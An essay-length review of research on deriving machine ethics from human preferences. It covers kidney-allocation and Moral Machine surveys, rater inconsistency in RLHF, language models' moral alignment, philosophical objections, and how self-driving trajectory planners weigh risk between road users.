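All these systems assume that people have fairly settled views that a survey can find. To test this, Keswani and colleagues asked people about 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers to the same pair changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers changed least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the features were evenly divided.

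People with settled values can still change their answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed weights who chooses A with a probability of 0.9 will pick B one time in ten, and will change answers more often in closer cases. But fixed weights don't explain all of the study's results. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, models from sessions further apart agreed less with one another, although this trend was weak. Some people kept changing how much importance they gave to different features. A Bradley-Terry model's error rate was about 16 percentage points higher when it was trained on the answers of the least stable people than when it was trained on those of the most stable.

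When people's answers change, it is also unclear which ones a system should follow. Some participants used fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or they might have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. The record of their choices looks the same either way. The people who stayed for three sessions may also have been more careful than the hundreds who passed the attention checks but dropped out, so these figures could overestimate how consistent the general public is.

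Interviews give some idea of what the records leave out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about how they would choose between kidney patients. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Half used cut-offs or other rules that give some units of a feature more weight than others. Someone might, for instance, ignore alcohol up to two drinks a day and count it heavily above that. A model that gives every drink the same weight would misrepresent this person, however many answers it was fitted to. A designer could add a cut-off to the model, but would first have to know that people use one. Thirteen participants thought AI might be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

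The same problem affects the training of chatbots and other language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two sets of such ratings. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what moral preference these ratings could reveal. In the other, a person gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Such extreme cases were not the norm, but the same person's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points 16.7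 percent of the time.

Such errors can skew the combined result rather than cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters in the second set gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. Inattention alone probably does not explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

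However, removing the inconsistent raters also makes the resulting system stricter. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone with more moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

### Language models and the human average

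Researchers now also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models and compare the answers with people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of these models, from very small ones to some with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most answered 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated how much each of the nine factors affected each model's choices. He then measured how far the nine results were from the human averages, using Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

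Larger models were generally closer to people. The distance was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so it was about 21 percent smaller for a model ten times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study doesn't show how close today's models are to people.

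A short distance means that a model gives the nine factors roughly the importance that Moral Machine users gave them on average. This is evidence that the model has learned something about people's preferences in such dilemmas, though it may have learned some of it from published accounts of the survey. Takemoto argues that the models could not simply have memorised the answers, because there are far too many possible dilemmas. But a model trained on text reporting that people prefer to spare children could apply that preference without having memorised any particular dilemma.

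The distance measures how far a model is from people, but not in what way it differs or whether the difference is a fault. The human effect for age was 0.49. A model that ignored age would be 0.49 away on that factor, and so would one that favoured the young twice as strongly as people do, with an effect of 0.98. Germany's ethics guidelines for automated driving forbid distinctions by age, so following them would move a model further from the human average. The measure also gives no credit for refusing to choose, which some people might think is the best response. *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, an earlier study by Takemoto, excluded any answer that did not clearly pick one of the two outcomes.

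Agreement with an average is also weaker evidence than agreement on individual cases. A model could match the average effect of age exactly but apply it in the wrong dilemmas, for example by sparing the young when people would save the larger group, and failing to spare them when people would. Close agreement of either kind would show only that the model copies people well, not that their answers should be copied. The St George's admissions program copied the judgements of a prejudiced panel.

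### A crash policy trained on two people's choices

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used human choices to train software to steer when braking cannot prevent a collision. They wrote 200 such scenarios, in which the software had to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. For each scenario, they worked out which action would hit the fewest pedestrians. They then showed people pairs of actions and asked which was more ethical. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and trained the software largely to choose actions the model scored highly.

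On test scenarios, the software chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians only 42.5 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the human choices and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, this rose to as much as 90.3 percent. They attribute the gap to the raters, who tended to favour staying on course or sacrificing the car's occupants over steering the danger towards someone else, even when steering would have hurt fewer people. They believe the software had learned the ethics people practise rather than ethics as philosophers define it.

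The evidence for this is thin because there were only two raters, both recruited from a college population. A program that always swerved left would have chosen the least harmful action in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the software trained on human choices never swerved left, although it did swerve right. The raters' preferences do not explain this, because a dislike of steering towards people should have made the software avoid both directions. Something probably went wrong in the training, and the researchers report that the model of the raters' preferences had overfitted to noise in their answers.

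The 42.5 percent figure measures agreement with the casualty rule, which the raters had never endorsed. To test whether the software had learned the raters' ethics, the researchers would have needed to compare its decisions with the raters' choices in scenarios not used in training.

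## Whether public moral opinion should guide machines

Even software that copied people's moral choices perfectly would be worth using only if those choices ought to guide it. The case for consulting the public begins with the fact that machines will act where someone may get hurt, whether or not anyone has asked people what they think. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a car's programming must include some rule for choosing between its passenger and a pedestrian, even if the car never faces that choice. They cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book *Moral Machines* to support the view that such software will need moral principles.

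People also have to accept the rules, or they may refuse to use the cars, as the Moral Machine's researchers point out. It is not obvious that experts have the authority to choose the rules for everyone else. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that the main ethical theories disagree even about the original trolley case. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would divert the trolley from five people to one. Some philosophers who put duties first think this is wrong, and a strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. These theories also rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions, and changes of wording can sway philosophers just as they sway other people. Savulescu and colleagues worry that ignoring the public would lead to "the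 tyranny of the unusual few".

The people who build and regulate the cars don't agree either. *'That's just weird'* (2025), an interview-style study of these experts, found complex opinions about whether cars should make life-and-death decisions at all, though some wanted them to.

### Approving of a car but not wanting to buy it

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76 percent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second asked 451 people about sacrificing the passenger to save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23 percent approved when a single pedestrian would be saved, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

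In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with another person, such as a family member. Even with a family member on board, they rated sacrificing the passengers to save more people as more moral than not. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each kind of car from 1 to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the car that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

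Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Participants seemed to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to want a car that puts its passengers first. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. But the 376 people in the fifth survey were, on average, against a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

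A law requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers whenever this would save more people could increase road deaths by putting people off buying these safer cars. Suppose a country would have 100 road deaths a year if people did all the driving, 20 if self-driving cars did all of it, and 19 if those cars also followed the law. If self-driving cars did half the driving, there would be 60 deaths without the law and 59.5 with it, provided the law did not affect sales. But if the law reduced the self-driving share from 50 to 49 percent, there would be about 60.3 deaths. The rarer such dilemmas are, the smaller the drop in sales needed to cancel out the law's benefit.

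The surveys are weak evidence about actual sales. Few people had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Passengers in a driverless taxi also don't buy the car, though they can refuse to ride in it. People in the surveys approved of the sacrifice, opposed a law requiring it and preferred not to buy a car that would make it, so anyone who wants to follow public opinion has to decide which of these opinions should count.

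### Whether a preference is a moral judgement

In a 2019 talk, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, the philosopher John Harris argued against basing life-and-death decisions on gut reactions. He said that a moral judgement requires weighing the considerations and finding reasons, so a preference alone is not enough. He compared relying on the Moral Machine website to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what shape they would prefer it to be. The website's users only had to click, without having to hear both sides and deliberate as a jury must before it convicts anyone.

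Harris thinks the law is better evidence of public morality than surveys are, because courts and legislatures have developed it over centuries. He cites the English case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy for food in 1884. The court ruled that necessity was no defence to murder. Harris doubts that a survey could justify overturning a principle that old.

This is a good argument against treating a survey result as the final decision. But Harris also relies on intuition when he proposes his own rule, that a car should risk itself and its occupants rather than choose which bystanders to kill. In one Moral Machine case, he calls it a "no-brainer" that a car with three passengers should hit a concrete barrier, trusting its safety features, rather than run over three old people on a crossing. Many people would probably disagree if the crash were certain to kill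 the passengers, given how few approved of sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian. Harris may be right, but he can't show this by calling the answer obvious. Savulescu and colleagues add that new technologies have no clear precedents, and that in a democracy public support is some reason to adopt a policy, though not a decisive one.

### Preferences that conflict with equal rights

Some popular preferences conflict with people's equal right to life. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life (Article 2) and forbids discrimination in securing it (Article 14). Suppose a government learned that most citizens would rather spare the old than the young, and required all cars to follow that preference. If a crash would kill either a child or a pensioner, the child would die every time, whereas a panicking driver might hit either. Majority support would not make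 this rule acceptable, because one purpose of rights is to protect people from majorities. Savulescu and colleagues note that in smaller studies many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability.

However, the Moral Machine may have made the public look more prejudiced than it is, because users had to choose which group to save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that also let people choose to treat both sides equally. With this option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent, and 61.1 percent wanted cars to treat people of all ages equally. Much of the conflict between public opinion and equal rights may therefore come from the survey's design.

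It is less clear what people want when one group is larger. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cite the same study as finding that 81.6 percent still preferred to save more lives and 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks the book has these two figures reversed. If so, one of the book's main empirical claims loses important support. But an intensive care study cited by Savulescu and colleagues also supports the claim. In that study, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

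*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that "equal" treatment is also ambiguous. For example, someone who chooses it might want the car to pick at random, to stay on course whoever is ahead, or to ignore age and status but still save the larger group. If a survey doesn't distinguish between these, engineers can't use it to decide which one to build.

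### Whether dilemmas can test a machine

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using trolley cases as benchmarks, which are datasets used to score and compare systems. Like Takemoto's distances, a score based on the Moral Machine answers measures only agreement with the average respondent.

LaCroix argues that this also misunderstands the purpose of the cases, which, as Lillehammer pointed out, is to explain why people judge them differently. Foot's real subject was abortion, and the tram was useful because people have fewer fixed opinions about trams. Comparing two cases shows at most that a certain principle would explain our intuitions, if we have them.

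Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with people is the closest we can get to measuring ethics. LaCroix grants this but objects that researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. A company could then call its car ethical merely because the car did well on a set of trolley cases.

That is a strong objection to the label "ethical", but researchers could answer it by saying that they measure agreement. LaCroix also says that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. This may be true of the cases philosophers argue about, but the Moral Machine also asked people to choose between humans and pets. Few people would accept a car that killed a child to spare a cat. A test of such cases could identify some bad software, although passing it would not prove the software was good.

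### Whether the surveys put people off safer cars

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the Moral Machine is largely responsible for the social dilemma. They say it presents only cases in which saving the most lives seems right. Most people think it is wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and permissible to let a trolley kill five strangers rather than divert it towards your own four children. If morality doesn't always require saving the most lives, a car that protects its passengers need not be immoral. They fear that the project has convinced people that they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. They also fear that this will delay the adoption of safer cars and that people will die as a result.

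Bonnefon and colleagues found the conflict in 2015, a year before the Moral Machine website launched, which counts against blaming the Moral Machine in particular. Their participants also approved of the sacrifice when they imagined a family member in the car, so the conflict doesn't arise only because surveys leave families out. Furey and Hill could reply that the 2015 surveys used the same narrow range of cases. But their evidence that the Moral Machine changed public attitudes is mainly its prominence in Google searches, and they did not measure whether people who had seen it were less willing to buy a car.

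The example of the four children also applies poorly to cars. Parents have special obligations to their children, but it is far from clear that manufacturers have similar obligations to their customers. And a family whose car always puts its passengers first must still cross the road in front of other people's cars, which may do the same. Furey and Hill are more convincing when they say that dilemmas cause very few of today's crashes. If self-driving cars prevent many ordinary crashes, they could save far more lives than they would lose by handling the occasional dilemma badly, so rejecting them over the dilemmas would be a mistake.

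### Whether machines should make moral decisions at all

Some critics object to machines making moral decisions wherever the morality comes from. Researchers call a machine capable of moral reasoning an artificial moral agent, and *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* reports that Wallach considers such machines necessary and inevitable. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) list the usual reasons for building them: they would prevent harm and immoral use, earn public trust, reason better than people do, and help us understand human morality. The two complain that nobody has examined these reasons closely enough, despite the money and attention given to the work.

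Hubert Etienne argues that ethical decisions should stay with human drivers. According to Rigley's summary of his paper in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), Etienne thinks that the chain of responsibility breaks down when a car makes an ethical decision, because a car is not a moral agent. He also argues that self-driving cars would kill different people from those human drivers kill, and so would save different people rather than more people. This second argument is weak. Rebuilding a dangerous junction may also change who dies there, but if deaths fall from ten a year to one, it has clearly done some good.

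The worry about responsibility is more serious, but it doesn't follow that the software should contain no moral judgements. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit ethical agents, whose actions are constrained to meet moral standards, and explicit ethical agents, which can justify their own largely autonomous actions. A car that slows near a school because engineers programmed it to is at most an implicit ethical agent, and its manufacturer can answer for the rule. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that driving software cannot be a moral agent because it cannot act for the right reasons. Even if so, the car still has to do something when a child runs into the road. Hölzer notes that asking a person to take over moments before a collision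 serves no useful purpose, so the car can't leave the decision to a person either.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, also think it is misleading to treat cars as moral agents, but they conclude that the rules for cars are a matter for politics. A driver in an emergency faces the moral question "What shall I do?", while a community regulating its cars faces the political question "What shall we do?". In their view, a community answers well if it promotes its own ultimate ends. The community could then use a survey to find out what its members want, without needing to establish what is morally right. But doing what most members want may still wrong the others, so the community needs limits on which preferences it follows.

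### Screening public opinion and testing it against theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that sets such limits while giving weight to public opinion. They base it on reflective equilibrium, a method developed from the work of the philosopher John Rawls. A person using this method compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers start with the public's judgements and look for a policy that fits both these judgements and the leading ethical theories, without trying to decide which theory is true.

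They first screen the survey data, excluding answers that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood. They also check that participants understood the questions, had time to think and represent the whole population. Finally, they look for evidence of what people actually do. Some virtual reality studies, for instance, suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas indicate.

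Where possible, citizens' juries then discuss the remaining views before policymakers compare them with the moral theories. If every reasonable theory rejects a view, such as a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, that view should not affect policy, however popular it is. If several theories support a popular view, it has a strong claim to become policy. Public opinion should count for more where the theories reasonably disagree than where they agree.

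Savulescu and colleagues accept that the preference for sparing the young is real and widespread, partly because users of different sexes, ages and incomes shared it. But most people in Bigman and Gray's study chose equal treatment when they could, which makes it doubtful that the preference should pass the screening.

The theories also disagree about age. Utilitarians would generally save the younger person, who has more well-being ahead of them. Kantians, who stress the equal dignity of all people, would ignore age. Contractualists ask which rule we would choose if we did not know who we would be. Suppose one person has 70 years left to live and another has 10. If you were equally likely to be either, you could expect 35 more years under a rule that saved the younger person, 20 if the car chose at random, and 5 if it saved the older one. If the two had 41 and 40 years left, you could expect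 20.5 years if the car saved the one with more time and 20.25 if it chose at random, so giving both a chance would reduce your expected remaining life by only three months.

The intensive care study found a similar pattern. People asked which of two infants to save chose the one who would live longer if the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss if it was as small as 41 years versus 40. Savulescu and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that large age differences might count and small ones should not. A self-driving car, for example, might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

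Paulo and Kirchmair use nearly the same method but reach a different conclusion. According to Hölzer, they think public opinion matters because moral theory is meant to guide people in practice, so it has to be accessible to them. They want philosophers to help the public deliberate by formulating principles and explaining their implications. But since the majority can be wrong, Paulo and Kirchmair also test its views against moral theories, and use human rights to decide when the result is unclear. They apply the right to equality in the case of age, because both the surveys and the theories conflict there, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

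Hölzer welcomes the tie-breaker but doubts that it adds a new moral consideration, since the ban on age discrimination may only repeat the Kantian argument. It may also rule out some policies without showing which of the others to choose. The original method has a similar gap. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu admits that it is unclear whether to change the theory or the intuition when they conflict. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies the method. Its advantage over averaging survey answers is that these people must give reasons, which others can examine and dispute.

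The dispute about age may matter little in practice for now. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, says that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age and cannot always count the people ahead. These systems also have to deal with risks rather than certain deaths. For example, Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider. To answer that, people would have to say how much extra risk to the passenger is acceptable to protect the rider.

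## How driving software weighs one person's risk against another's

Almost every path a car can take shifts some risk from one person to another. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. The further the car keeps from the lorry, the safer its occupants are and the greater the risk to the cyclist. The car therefore distributes risk between people even when nobody is about to crash. The engineers who write its trajectory planner can decide how much one person's risk counts against another's, or they can use a formula that implies an answer they didn't choose.

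In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp set out to decide openly how driving software should weigh one person's risk against another's. They built their planner at the Technical University of Munich and published the final version of the study in a journal in 2023.

### How the planner scores a path

The Munich planner first generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, each with its own speeds and sideways movements. A neural network then predicts where each of the other road users will be at each moment, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely ones around it. The planner uses this spread and the sizes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision with each road user at each point along each path.

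The planner also needs to know how badly a collision would hurt each party. It starts with the change in speed that party A would undergo in a collision with party B:

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

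A curve fitted to American crash records converts this change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. The planner uses a different curve for pedestrians and cyclists than for people inside vehicles. It multiplies the harm score by the probability of the collision to get the risk at each moment, and takes the highest value as that person's risk for the whole path.

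Geisslinger and colleagues made several moral choices in this harm model. They left out age and gender, and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In the crash data, a blow to the driver's side of a car did more harm than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. They adjusted for this difference, which would have biased the planner toward hitting cars on the passenger's side. The adjusted model is less accurate for a car that contains only a driver, but it doesn't give a passenger less weight just because most passenger seats are empty.

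Finally, the planner discards paths that the car can't physically follow or that are too dangerous, as long as better ones are available. It picks the remaining path with the lowest combined penalty for risk, discomfort and slow progress, and after one time step it starts again with new predictions.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with one car approaching in the other lane and another following behind. These invented figures give each person's risk in arbitrary units:

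| Option | Occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Following driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Wait behind | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

If the car has to overtake, a planner that minimises total risk chooses the close pass, which has a total risk of 10, compared with 11 for the wide pass. This lowers the total by only 1 but puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist. A planner that gives priority to the worst-off, here the person at the highest risk, chooses the wide pass, where the highest individual risk is 4 rather than 9. If the car can wait, both planners choose to wait. A planner that protects only the occupant still chooses the close pass, because the occupant's risk is 1 in the close pass and 2 while waiting.

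Waiting also delays the passengers, and the planner has to measure that delay in the same units as risk. If the delay counts for more than 3 units, the planner that minimises total risk will overtake and pass close. The planner that protects the worst-off will overtake if the delay counts for more than 1 unit, but it will pass wide. The value the engineers put on the passengers' time may therefore matter as much to the cyclist as the principle they choose.

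*Autonomous driving* (2023), TUM's announcement of the Munich planner, describes a similar case with an oncoming lorry. It says that in unclear cases the car waits until the risk to everyone is acceptable.

### The five principles

The Munich planner combines four principles in its risk cost and enforces a fifth as a limit. One of the four is to minimize total risk, which the planner represents as the average of everyone's risks. Geisslinger and colleagues use the average instead of the sum so that the weights in the risk cost mean the same thing however many people are nearby.

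The planner measures how equally it treats people by the average difference in risk between every pair of them. In the cyclist example, the average risk is 2.5 for the close pass and 2.75 for the wide one, but the average difference is about 4.7 for the close pass and 2.2 for the wide one. If the planner used only these two terms, weighting equality just over a tenth as heavily as average risk would be enough to make the car pass wide.

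Equality would be a terrible principle by itself, however. In one of Geisslinger's examples, following it would mean choosing certain, maximal injury to two people over a 10 percent chance of slight injury to one of them, because the first option exposes both to the same risk.

The term for the worst-off uses harm instead of risk, unlike the version in the cyclist example. It takes the severity of the worst injury anyone might suffer on a path, however unlikely, and raises it to a power that keeps the term on a similar scale to the others. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this principle to John Rawls's theory of justice.

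The worst-off term ignores probability, which has odd results. Suppose one path will certainly cause two people harms of 0.6 and 0.5, while another gives each of them a 50 percent chance of a harm of 1. The worst-off term favours the first path, although its total risk is higher (1.1 against 1.0). It would still favour the first path if the second path's chance of harm were one in a million.

According to a later study by Tolksdorf and colleagues, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. They can, but this isn't much of an objection to a weighted formula, since the weights are there to settle such conflicts. The objection about context is more serious for the worst-off term. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions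 of a society, and it is far from obvious that a principle for choosing them should also govern a two-second manoeuvre.

The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk faced by people who create danger. Each person has a responsibility value r between 0 and 1, and the average-risk term counts only (1 − r) times that person's risk. The planner works out where each road user could legally go and treats them as partly responsible for a collision outside that area. Every motor vehicle also has a small responsibility because its mass endangers others.

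This discount can change a decision. If the cyclist in the example had broken a traffic rule and had an r of 0.5, while everyone else had an r of 0, the total for the close pass would fall to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the total for waiting to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. A planner that minimised this total would choose the close pass even if waiting took no extra time.

Geisslinger and colleagues always keep r below 1, so the planner gives some weight to a responsible person's safety and never gains by endangering them. They also accept that software has limited information and may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. They leave the exact values of r to future research.

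The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner must choose a path within the limit if one exists. Otherwise, it chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car followed a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the cost function allowed more risk the further the car fell below its target speed, and the car overtook. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already set such limits implicitly. A numerical limit would make this kind of decision easier to see and debate.

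### Who set the weights

In their first simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights, but they thought the final weights should come from a social consensus. Geisslinger later ran an online survey to find weights for total risk, equality and the worst-off. Excluding anyone who answered any question in under two seconds left 247 of the 273 participants. About 80 percent were men, and most participants were German and in their twenties.

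Each of the survey's nine questions described two options for two imaginary people, with no mention of cars, and gave a probability and a severity of harm for each person. In the example that participants saw beforehand, option A gave one person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1, the greatest possible. The total risk is 0.48 in both, so the choice depends on whether someone cares more about sharing the risk evenly, which favours B, or about avoiding the worst injury, which favours A.

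The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. For 80.6 percent of participants, some set of weights was consistent with all nine answers, whereas random answers would pass this test only about 7 percent of the time. So the formula describes most people's choices in such questions well. But participants disagreed widely, and their weights for the worst-off were spread over about 85 percentage points. As with the Moral Machine, few of them may have held the average view.

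The survey also did not ask how much risk people would accept to save time. Geisslinger chose by experiment how heavily the basic planner should weigh risk against speed and lane position, and kept that weight fixed. A small and unusual part of the public therefore helped to decide how the car should divide risk between people, but not how much risk it should take to keep moving, which an engineer decided.

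### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. The table gives the total harm from all crashes, on the scale where 1 is the greatest possible injury to one party:

| What the planner considers | Car's occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
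| No risk at all | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Occupants' risk only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Three principles, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the planner that protected only its own occupants caused just slightly more than half the harm of the one that ignored risk, because avoiding a crash usually protects people outside the vehicle too.

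Replacing the selfish planner with one that used the survey weights reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 percent but hardly changed total harm. About two thirds of the resulting increase fell on people in other vehicles and a third on the car's own occupants. Someone might defend this shift because people in vehicles are better protected and bring more danger to the road, but the people in the other vehicles had not chosen the planner either.

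In these scenarios, the survey weights, which add equality and priority for the worst-off, produced almost the same results as total risk alone. Using only the worst-off term was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, and it hurt pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. This is likely because the term ignores probability, so the car may avoid a remote chance of a terrible crash by accepting a more likely crash that is slightly less severe.

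Adding a maximum acceptable risk reduced harm much more than changing from selfish to survey weights had. With a limit of one in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share stayed about the same. With a stricter limit of one in a million, total harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger suggests this was because the other vehicles followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so slowing down or stopping could itself cause a crash.

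That limitation affects all the results. Vehicles that would have braked in reality sometimes drove into the back of the car, and Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle at all. Many scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so the totals do not predict injuries on real roads. Few crashes involved pedestrians or cyclists, and differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

### Fixed safe distances

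A planner can also follow rules about safe driving without calculating everyone's risk. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted software that engineers could prove safe, because test driving would take too long. They estimated that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause a thousandth as many deaths per hour as human drivers, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

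"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" accepts that no car can avoid every crash, since other drivers may hit it whatever it does. It proposes five rules meant to ensure that the car never causes one: the car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others fail to give it, and it must be careful where visibility is poor and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

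The first rule requires a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the front car brakes at b_f without warning, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at b_r. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

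Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and can then brake at 4 m/s². It travels 7.9 metres before it brakes and another 34.0 metres before it stops. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it will stop in 14.1 metres, so the gap must be about 27.8 metres. At only 6 m/s², the front car will take 18.8 metres to stop, and a gap of about 23.2 metres is enough.

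The rear car can't know how hard the car in front is able to brake, so somebody has to decide how much braking to allow for. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane could carry about 1,950 cars an hour with the lower braking figure and 1,670 with the higher one. Allowing for the front car to stop instantly would require a gap of 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other. The proof that the rear car will not hit the one in front holds only if those assumptions are correct.

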